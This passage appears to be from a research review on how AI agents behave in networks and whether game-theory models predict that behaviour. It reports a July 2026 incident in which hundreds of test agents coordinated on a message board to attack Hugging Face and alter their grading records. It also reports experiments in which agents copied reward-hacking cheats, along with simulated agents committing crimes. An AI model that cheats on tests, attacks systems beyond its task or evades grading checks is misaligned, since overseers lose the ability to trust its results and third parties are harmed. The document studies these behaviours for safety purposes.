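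The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the deceiver's position. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag when none of them was deceptive:

| Whose messages players saw | Players told about the limits | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the models reasoned about the messages they couldn't see, not because they lacked the information. But the shorter instructions, which left out the explanation, also left out the number of players, so a model might not have known that any message was missing. Those instructions raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when players saw every message.

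## What AI agents did when they interacted freely

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could communicate and which moves they could make. Several records from 2026 cover AI agents that found their own partners or chose among a wide range of actions. These settings are closer to real use, but most records describe one-time events, so it is hard to tell what caused them.

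### The message board of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

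Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete, and they came across one another while looking for ways to cheat. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore describes agents that had already found the board, not a random sample. An agent with an ordinary task might be much less likely to join an attack.

One agent set up the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with its task, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. Many more arrived after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. METR estimates that about 60% of the board's messages and files related to the attack.

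A few agents directed much of the work. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived and became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

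Any agent that looked at the board could read the messages on it, so the network of who could read whom was close to complete. The assignments formed a network with hubs. Nobody designed either pattern, and the agents faced no penalty for each link, unlike the players in network creation games.

METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data are missing a small fraction of the communication. Nobody has rerun the test without the board or without the coordinators, so we don't know how many agents would have attacked in either case.

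METR also published the times at which 1,206 agents first read the board, joined the attack and stopped running. From these data Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, counts 684 attackers and calculates what share of the agents on the board was attacking at each point:

| Time (UTC) | Share of agents on the board taking part |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 14:00, to 10 July, 22:00 | about 22% |
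| 11 July, 09:30 | 50% |
| 11 July, late evening | about 92% |

According to METR's summary, the attack started on 11 July, so the agents listed in the data as attacking before then may have been preparing for it.

Of the 704 agents still running after about 11:00 on 11 July, 88% joined at some point, compared with 13% of the 502 whose runs had ended by then. Activity dropped early on 12 July, when a fifth of all the runs ended within 15 minutes. METR suspects that an external process stopped them, so the drop is not evidence that the agents had decided to stop.

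### A model of the decision to join

Graber models the incident as a mean-field game, in which every agent makes the best choice for itself and the population totals follow from those choices. Each agent chooses when to attack, if at all, and cannot stop once it has started.

By the time of the attack, every agent on the board could produce a correct answer to its task. But the agents believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer and reject it if they had cheated. The published version of the test did make this check, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

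In the model, an agent attacks in the hope of changing the record of how it got its answer. Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if

π × (ψ + ε × a × M) > (1 − π) × η

where

- π is the probability, in the agent's view, that the grader checks how it got its answer;
- ψ is the rate at which a single attacker manages to fix its own record;
- a is the amount each attacker adds to the rate at which the group finds a method that works for everyone;
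- M is the number of agents on the board, all of whom would benefit from such a method;
- ε is the weight the agent gives to that shared benefit;
- η is the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught, which would leave it with a score of zero.

The left side is the gain from attacking, since changing the record helps only if the grader checks it. The right side is the loss, since an agent that is caught loses a pass only if the grader would otherwise have accepted its answer.

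Solving for π gives the threshold:

π = η ÷ (η + ψ + ε × a × M)

with M at its highest value. Graber proves that if all the agents' beliefs are at or below this threshold, nobody attacks.

Suppose ψ is 1, η is 10 and agents give no weight to the shared benefit. The threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. An agent that is 95% sure of a check attacks, because 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 10, but an agent that is only 50% sure does not. If somebody finds a technique that doubles ψ, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 12, or 83%.

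The agents most convinced that the grader is strict therefore have the strongest reason to attack. An operator could remove the motive by announcing that it does not check for cheating, but the test would then be useless. Graber prefers to make the record impossible for agents to alter, which sets both ψ and a to zero. No agent with any doubt about the check would then gain by attacking. Graber concedes that this result is nearly true by definition, because changing the record is the only benefit of attacking in the model. An operator could also raise η with decoy files that trigger an alarm when used.

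The agents' belief that reading a ready-made answer on the board would leave a permanent trace in their records may also explain which agents came to it. With π at 50%, reading the board raises an agent's chance of passing from zero to 50% if its task is impossible, but lowers it from 100% to 50% if the agent could have solved the task itself. The 100% figure assumes that an agent always solves a solvable task, so it overstates how much such an agent loses by reading. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of the test.

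### What the model reproduced and what it was given

In the simplest version, all agents share one belief and the attackers' abilities never change. Given the real arrival and departure times, this version closely matched the share of agents that ever attacked (54%, compared with 57% in the record) and the hour of the sudden rise. It did not reproduce the long period at 22%, and it had 309 agents joining in the busiest hour, compared with 100 in the record. An S-shaped curve with no theory behind it fitted the growth in the number of attackers better than this version did.

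In reality, attacking became more useful over time because agents made a series of discoveries and posted them on the board. Graber tried to reproduce these discoveries in the model by making one more likely when more agents were attacking. When the model allowed only one discovery, it typically came 11 hours after the rise in attacking it was supposed to cause. In a version where knowledge built up gradually, the delay was about 20 hours. Graber explains the delay as a form of free-riding, because a new technique would help every attacker, so agents that expect one do better to wait while others look for it.

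METR's account suggests instead that a dozen or so agents made the discoveries, at least once on another agent's instructions. Around a hundred more reproduced the discoveries and prepared them for general use, and the other several hundred attackers used the results. A mean-field model treats all agents as interchangeable, so it can describe the attackers who used the results but not the few agents who made the discoveries.

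Graber then gave the model the times of six discoveries and let agents differ in how strongly they believed in the check. This version fitted the growth in the number of attackers with less than half the error of the S-shaped curve. Taking away the agents' advance knowledge of the discovery times made little difference to the fit. One of the best-fitting settings has the same ratio of η to ψ as the example above, and each discovery doubles ψ. From Graber's distribution of beliefs, one can calculate how many agents would be above the threshold at each stage:

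| After | Threshold for π | Agents above it |
|---|---|---|
| no discoveries | 91% | 19% |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 83% | 21% |
| 10 July, about 11:50 | 71% | 26% |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 56% | 35% |
| 11 July, about 08:20 | 38% | 49% |
| 11 July, about 11:10 | 24% | 67% |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | 14% | 85% |

The steady minority consists of agents that were nearly certain of the check from the start. The four discoveries on 11 July then bring in most of the others within half a day. This setting matched five of the six features Graber tried to reproduce from the record, within margins Graber chose. At the end, 83% of agents were attacking instead of 92%.

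In this setting the agents don't influence one another's decisions. Each compares its own belief with what attacking can currently achieve, and hundreds join at about the same time because a discovery becomes public. In the simplest version, one agent's attack makes attacking less attractive to others, because it brings closer a method that everyone could use. So hundreds of agents joining at once is not enough to show that they copied one another.

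It doesn't show that they made their decisions independently either. The model's agents are independent only once the discoveries are public, and most of them would never have heard of any discovery without the board. The timing of the rise depends largely on the six times that Graber put in. Nobody has measured the agents' beliefs, and Graber chose the distribution because it fitted. The transcripts might contain evidence of those beliefs.

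METR's classification of motives is consistent with a search for information. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR linked 97 to a wish for information about the grader or access to it, 25 to a direct assignment and 21 to helping other agents; an agent could have several motives. A researcher could measure the coordinators' influence by comparing agents with and without assignments that reached the board at the same hour and had the same time left to run, but the published data do not show which agents received assignments.

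Graber's paper is a preprint, and Graber discloses substantial help from large language models with programming, literature search and drafting. The code is public, so other researchers can rerun the calculations.

### A controlled test of copying

A researcher can more easily tell whether agents copy one another by controlling what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Getting past the faulty test by breaking these rules counted as cheating.

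In one experiment Vaid planted a record of teammates' earlier work and varied how many of them had cheated and had their code accepted. The table shows how often agents then cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid decided what each agent saw, so the increase must come from the record. The increase does not happen with every model. In a similar test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

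The 44% in the first row shows that agents can also start cheating without an example. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when working alone with that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. As in Graber's model, information about grading changed many agents' behaviour at once.

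Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents can learn a method that works on the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. The verdict still matters, because a one-line notice that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one of the two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2% of the time.

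Copying cannot explain all of this. Before the first of those rounds, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code, and they were about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose. Most of the initial 11% must have thought of cheating without seeing it. Seeing honest attempts fail may have prompted them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Even if all six neighbours cheated in that first round, so did at least 8% of the agents without a cheating neighbour. The 2% figure must therefore be an average that includes other rounds or conditions, and the comparison with 44% probably overstates the effect of neighbours.

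On the other problem, no agents cheated, although those networks also had a planted cheater. Judging by the number of agents, four of the 12 networks used this problem. The evidence that cheating spreads through a large network therefore comes from a single programming problem.

Half of the networks were clustered lattices, and half had random links. Cheating reached 34% on the random networks and 26% on the lattices. Judging from the averages, the experiment appears to have compared two networks of each kind, and Vaid warns that it had little power to detect a difference.

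### When other agents report the cheating

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in a simulated mathematics conference. According to Graber's summary, a way to exploit the grading system spread among about a hundred agents through their shared infrastructure, and agents that had not cheated checked the others' work. Vaid adds that some agents reported the cheating to the whole group but had no way to stop it.

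Neither summary gives the number of runs. Measuring the reports' effect would require some runs in which the same cheat appeared but nobody could report it, and others in which the reporters could remove it.

Vaid made part of this comparison in small teams. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected. Only 12 did after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. Timing seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12%, compared with 30% without them.

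These warnings worked without any penalty, whereas in Song and colleagues' deception model, investigators reduce deception by lowering the deceiver's payoff. A reminder of the rule may be enough for a language model inclined to follow it, but it would probably do less against an agent committed to cheating.

### Simulated societies and open forums

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), at the company Emergence AI, argue that short tests cannot show how agents drift over weeks, govern themselves or influence agents built on other models. They built Emergence World, a continuously running simulation, to measure these behaviors.

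*Emergence World*, by the newsletter writer aigovernancelead, describes five worlds that ran in parallel for 15 days in May 2026, with ten agents each. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 Mini), and the fifth used a mix of them. Agents had professions, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including destructive ones such as arson. They also needed credits to survive.

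Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports that Claude's world was the safest, while the agents in Grok's world committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. That is at least 45 crimes a day, or more than four per agent.

Emergence AI ran each world only once, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The ten agents in a world are not ten independent results, because one early fire or theft could lead to others. In Flint and colleagues' naming-game simulations, a few chance choices at the start could also decide what a small group did. Emergence AI would need to run each world many times to see whether Grok's usually ended the same way. Repeating the mixed world with different proportions of each model could show whether agents behave differently among neighbours built on another model.

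On Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, nobody assigns the links between agents. A researcher can measure the network's topology and look for hubs by counting who replies to whom. But this is only one network, and mapping it can't show that the links change how agents behave. Two agents that reply to each other may post similar things because one influenced the other, or because their owners gave them similar instructions. To tell which, a researcher would have to randomly change which posts some agents see, then compare their later behaviour with that of the other agents.

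## When a toy model's finding holds for advanced AI

To apply a toy model's result to an AI system, a researcher needs an argument with three premises:

- mechanism: in the model, some process produces the outcome under stated conditions;
- match: the AI system meets those conditions;
- no override: nothing else in the AI system cancels the process.

If all three premises are true, the same outcome will occur in the AI system. Santos and Pacheco, for example, found that hubs spread cooperation because a hub's many links give it a high income, which leads its neighbours to copy it. Suppose a company expects the same from a coordinating agent that works with fifty others. The mechanism matches only if the coordinator's gains add up over its partners, each link reduces those gains only slightly, and the partners copy agents that earn more. The "no override" premise requires, among other things,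 that the partners' instructions leave them free to change their behaviour.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the three premises, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 51% sure that all three are true. If one were false, the outcome could still occur, but the model would no longer be a reason to expect it.

A proof or a simulation can establish the mechanism in a toy model. Rerunning the simulation provides no evidence that an advanced AI system matches the model or that nothing in the system overrides the mechanism, because those are facts about the AI system.

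### How AI agents differ from simulated ones

Most of the network models assume that agents copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The people in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment did not do this, and neither did the language models in Ilami and Heydari's public goods game. In that game, tight clusters were associated with less cooperation instead of more.

Language models may also respond to payoffs in ways that no standard update rule describes. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling would not affect an agent that works out its best reply or one that always copies the best earner. It would affect an agent that follows the Fermi rule, because multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as cutting the noise level K to a tenth. Huynh and colleagues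 report that the cooperation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large was sensitive to the stakes, which rules out best reply and copying the best earner but not the Fermi rule. They also ran the games in English and Vietnamese, and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, an effect the Fermi rule has no term for.

Simulated agents pursue their payoffs because the modeller programmed them to, but a trained AI system does not necessarily pursue its reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward at the time, and the system usually receives no more reward once training ends. In Casheekar and Tangirala's reporting game, for example, the pressure to stay silent acts through training. Finished models in the same situation would not face that pressure and would act on whatever they had learned elsewhere. A payoff written into a prompt is only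 text, and the model may give it more or less weight than the rest of its instructions.

A simulated agent can use only the links and moves that the modeller gives it. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were each supposed to work alone, so a faithful model of the planned test would have had no links between agents, and neither the message board nor the attack could have occurred in it. A modeller could have included these possibilities only by anticipating them.

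Many models also assume that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose five agents vote on a decision and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if all five are copies of one model and always make the same error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this failure "monoculture collapse" and warn that testing one agent cannot reveal it. Copies of a real model can behave very similarly. In He and colleagues' search task, nearly all of them started from the same cell. A simulation that starts with random strategies would miss this similarity.

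Finally, an AI agent may recognise a test. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model that plays it "correctly" may be repeating the standard analysis. The agents in the July incident reasoned about how the grader worked. If agents behave differently when they believe somebody is testing them, even careful test results may not match how the agents behave in use.

### What a toy model can still show

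Some claims require only showing that a mechanism can work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) gives an example from philosophy. W. V. Quine argued that words cannot acquire meaning by convention unless a linguistic convention already exists. Brian Skyrms later built models in which meaning emerges from simple learning and evolution. One such model was enough to answer Quine, whether or not any real language began that way.

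The reporting game shows that AI agents trained on a shared reward can stay stuck not reporting, even though the team would earn more if everyone reported. This refutes the general claim that such training always finds the best policy for the team. It doesn't refute narrower claims, such as that large language models don't get stuck this way. Only an example with large language models would refute that. Showing that an outcome is possible also doesn't establish how likely it is, which is usually what an operator needs to know.

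A second defence is that a model can get the sizes of effects wrong and still rank the options correctly, if the factors it leaves out affect every option about equally. This defence fails for a factor like Masuda's link fee, which made no difference on regular networks but removed the lead that scale-free networks had over them.

Rankings don't always hold when the details of a model change. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of positions for committed agents held whichever language model supplied the policy, but the ranking of networks by speed of agreement often failed for Llama. In Roca and colleagues' snowdrift games, changing the update rule was enough to make a lattice hinder cooperation instead of helping it. A ranking therefore needs its own test, even though it is a weaker claim than a specific number.

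The third defence is that game theory's predictions might improve as AI becomes more capable. The theory assumes that players work out their best choice. Weak language models make arithmetic errors and respond to irrelevant wording, but stronger ones might calculate as the theory assumes. Even if this is right, it supports only the models that assume calculating players, such as those behind the price of anarchy and other equilibrium results. The rule b/c > k and most of the simulations assume agents that imitate, and more capable agents might fit those models less well.

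### Do more capable models play as theory predicts?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend a token to add one token to another member's payoff or take three away. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal.

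If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 23% of each token it puts in. Theory therefore predicts that self-interested players contribute nothing, and that they never pay to punish. Each would then earn 40 tokens per round, compared with 52 if everyone contributed everything. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff per round |
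|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first two rows show ordinary models. Two other ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, also had no free-riders. The two o1 models came closer to the selfish prediction, which somewhat supports the capability defence.

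But GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in many ways besides reasoning. The o3-mini rows make a better comparison because they show the same model reasoning for progressively longer. As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose, away from the predicted zero, while the share of free-riders fell and then rose.

The payoffs support the same conclusion. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total, a reward leaves the total unchanged, and a punishment reduces it by four tokens. Without punishment, the agents with high reasoning would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5 each. They earned 37.0, so punishment must have destroyed over ten tokens per agent per round. In theory, selfish players would have earned more, because they would have kept their 40. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and the game had no network, so the result shows only that more reasoning does not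 reliably produce either cooperation or textbook self-interest.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies newer models using a game about a race between AI companies, like the one that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated. In each round, a company moves forward 1 step if it plays Safe and 1.5 steps if it plays Unsafe, and Unsafe also has a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front wins 100, or the two split the prize if they are level. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

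An evolutionary model of this game predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level. Three Gemini models gradually played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, from 84% to 100% of the time at the lowest level down to 54% to 70% at the highest.

Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the theory. It played Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. However, it played Unsafe in only 33% of its decisions over the first five rounds. If it ran equally many races at each risk level, it must have played almost entirely Safe at the middle level, where the theory predicts 98% Unsafe, so it switched as sharply as predicted but at a lower risk. A simple habit of avoiding large risks would produce the same pattern, so the switch doesn't show that the model calculated its best reply.

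Instructions could also outweigh the payoffs. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in the prompt as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 82 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 50 to 98 points for the other models tested. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to Unsafe play. The game's payoffs alone did not determine what the models would do, so a prediction based only on payoffs fails the "no override" premise. The shift doesn't prove that the models were irrational, because a rational player with bolder preferences would also take more risks.

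### When the same game looks different

A rational player would make the same choice however the game is described. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, does this. They first checked whether it could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Ilami and Heydari's agents were also copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so a similar check on them would be worthwhile.

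In one test, the prompt included a card with the immediate payoff, progress and risk of each possible move. The rules stayed the same, but Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference built up later, as each choice altered the situation in the next round. Each version had 30 races and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The card also did arithmetic that the model usually got wrong. Changing a choice after such a correction is consistent with trying to act rationally, so this test is only weak evidence against the capability defence.

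In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. Six of the stories changed the model's play, by up to 34 percentage points, when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Pham and colleagues call this result confounded because the letters did not vary independently of the repetitions, so it may not show that the model plays inconsistently. The model also failed the accompanying comprehension test.

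Both results could simply reflect a weak model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the prompt described the agent as a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff. The same description was presented as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing the format alone moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another leading model's rate by only 1 point.

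Greater capability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant wording, though some models do. A researcher relying on the capability defence has to test the particular model with several wordings of the same game.

### A claim that topology matters and alignment does not

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the safety of a group of AI agents depends primarily on who sees whose output, not on the size or alignment of the models. If this is right, how well a toy model matches an AI system would depend mostly on the network, and much less on the differences between language models and simulated agents.

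Their experiment used 5,760 invented loan applications and four agents with different roles: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents formed a chain, and each read the earlier agents' opinions before giving its own. Four roles can stand in 24 different orders. In the other arrangement, the agents judged each application separately and a fifth agent, the judge, combined their answers. The results for two Llama models were:

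| Model | Approved in the chain, lowest to highest order | Approved in the chain, average | Approved with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 36% to 95% | 81% | 98% |
| 70 billion parameters | 72% to 93% | 83% | 82% |

With the larger model, at least a fifth of the applications received different decisions depending on the order of the agents. A bank that tested only one order could badly misjudge its system, so Bajaj and colleagues have good reason to ask developers to test several.

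The experiment doesn't support the rest of the claim. Bajaj and colleagues kept the role prompts fixed and never compared better-aligned models with worse-aligned ones, so their results show that topology can make a difference but not that alignment makes none. They answer the objection that the same four agents appeared in every order, so no misaligned agent could explain the variation. But the chain had the same shape in all 24 cases, and only the roles' positions changed. Reordering four agents with the same instructions would have changed nothing, so the effect comes from the agents' differences and their positions together.

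The results also depended on the model's size. The gap between the lowest and highest order was 59 points in the small model and about 22 in the large one, although Bajaj and colleagues write that scaling strengthens the effect. Moving from the chain to the judge raised approvals by 17 points in the small model and lowered them by 1 point in the large one. With the judge, the small model approved nearly everyone, including 95% of applicants with low credit scores. The large model approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

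Large models in a chain agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error, while small ones agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. This is the paper's best evidence that larger models make the problem worse. Some of the agreement must come from influence, since otherwise the order would not matter. The rest may arise because four copies of a capable model would have reached the same decision separately. Comparing the chain with the four independent opinions collected for the judge would show how much of the agreement comes from influence.

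A weaker claim remains, that safety depends on topology as well as on the models. This fits the experiments of Chataigner and colleagues and of Passaro and colleagues, where the effect of a network varied with the language model, so a toy model has to account for both.

### Varying the assumptions

A researcher can check the mechanism by changing each assumption and seeing whether the result still holds. Rosenstock and colleagues did this for a well-known finding about scientists who share evidence, from Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). The scientists can be pictured as doctors choosing between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works slightly more often, though the doctors don't know that. Each doctor uses the drug that seems better, then updates its beliefs using its own results and those of the doctors it is linked to. Zollman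 found that doctors linked in a ring were more likely to settle on the better drug than doctors in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, but they took longer. In the complete network, a run of bad luck could lead everyone to drop the new drug, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake.

Zollman set the old drug's success rate at 50% and the new drug's at 50.1%. If a doctor treats 1,000 patients, chance typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference, so misleading results are common. If the new drug worked 60% of the time, the real difference would be over six times the typical effect of chance, and misleading results would be rare.

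Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulation with success rates of up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100, and between 1 and 6,000 trials per agent in each round. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. The ring had a notable advantage only when the group was small, each agent collected little data and the two options were almost equally good. In other settings, having fewer links only slowed learning. A developer who restricted communication among a hundred capable AI agents because of Zollman's result might therefore slow their learning for no benefit.

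They conclude that a model of this kind most deserves follow-up when its result is robust or when there is good reason to think its conditions hold in reality. So a result that holds only in a narrow range of conditions can still be useful. An operator can count its agents, measure how much data each collects and estimate how close the options are. If all three fall in that range, the model is a good match for the operator's system, even though the result is fragile outside that range.

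Testing every combination of assumptions quickly becomes impractical, since ten assumptions with three options each give 59,049 combinations. Changing one assumption at a time needs only 21 settings but can miss combinations that matter, such as a link fee that changes the outcome only on networks with hubs. Ye and colleagues suggest a modest check for a simulation used only to suggest an idea, a broader check for one used to explain a mechanism, and the broadest for one used to guide policy. For language models, they suggest varying the wording as well as the design.

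A result that holds in every version of a model may still depend on an assumption that all the versions share. For example, if no version lets agents create their own links, the result may not hold for agents that do.

### Rebuilding, measuring and predicting

Another researcher can test whether a model's result follows from its stated rules by rebuilding the model from its published description. Some published models contain errors. A reader noticed one in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, a network model of scientists who prefer to act like their neighbours, and is thanked in the updated version (2023). Rebuilding would also reveal the conflicting penalties in Kim and Lee's paper and the reversed penalty in Song and colleagues' paper.

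Huynh and colleagues' experiment also needs such a check. Two entries are swapped in their printed payoff table for the lowest stakes. With those numbers, one option is better for each player whatever the other does, and both players do best when both choose it, so there is no dilemma. If the prompts contained the same error, the low-stakes and normal-stakes results would come from two different games.

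Researchers can test whether AI agents follow a toy model's decision rule by measuring the agents' rule directly, as Flint and colleagues did when they recorded a model's response to every possible memory. Huynh and colleagues instead inferred strategies from behaviour. They generated games played by four known strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move, with and without a few random errors. They trained a classifier to recognise each strategy in these games, then applied it to games played by language models. The classifier can identify only the strategies it was trained on, and some games contain too little information to tell those strategies apart. If both players always cooperate, for example, an agent that copies its partner looks the same as one that cooperates unconditionally. A researcher would have to make the partner defect occasionally to distinguish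 them.

A rule measured on one agent holds only for that agent. Reid and colleagues point out that changing a prompt's wording or adding a software tool amounts to testing a different agent, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement after such changes.

The most demanding check is to predict data that nobody has collected yet. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, did this for human players. They gave GPT-4o instructions based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason, and adjusted the mix of instructions to fit fewer than 200 answers from an earlier experiment. They then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and, after registering their plan, had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players gave 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o without the instructions.

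Manning and Horton drew the games at random, so their result applies to all 883,320, including those nobody played. They also found that instructions with no basis in theory, such as Myers-Briggs personality types, could match people's choices in one game but fail in similar ones. A good fit to a single data set is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in other cases. Graber's model of the July incident was fitted to that one event, given the times of the discoveries as inputs, and has not yet predicted another.

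Manning and Horton predicted the behavior of human players, and only their first move in each game, but the same design could work for AI agents. An operator could define a range of tasks, networks and team sizes, draw some at random, and publish the model's predictions before running real agents. Accurate predictions would be joint evidence that the model matches the agents and that nothing overrides the modeled effect, at least within that range.

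Few simulations with language models have been tested this way. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that language models may make simulated people more realistic but also bring new uncertainty, because their workings are hidden, their answers vary at random and with the prompt, and their training adds cultural and other biases. These problems add to the difficulty researchers already had in validating simpler agent-based models. Ye and colleagues add that most validation checks whether a simulation resembles reality, for instance whether human judges find it convincing, and that few studies test whether the outcome holds under reasonable changes in design. Whether a simulation looks convincing is an especially weak test here, because language models learn to produce plausible text whether or not the process behind it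 resembles the real one.

The criticism is weaker when the language models represent AI agents instead of imitating people, because the model being studied may be the same system that a company will use. The company will give it different instructions, tools and partners, so researchers still need to check how well the simulation matches real use.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose a simple correction for what a simulation leaves out. The operator multiplies the failure rate in the simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, to estimate the likely rate in real use. They advise a smaller factor for well-validated simulations of restricted settings and a larger one for complex settings, but leave the exact number to the operator's judgement. If p is 2% and n is 5, the operator would plan for a failure rate of 10%.

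Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a correction factor adjusts it in the right direction for most purposes, because it keeps an operator from treating the simulated rate as a forecast. But the result has serious faults as an estimate. The correction misses failures that never occur in the simulation, because any factor times zero is zero. If 100 runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as 3%, so the operator can multiply 3% instead. This does not help when the simulation makes the failure impossible, as when real agents build a message board that the modeller did not include.

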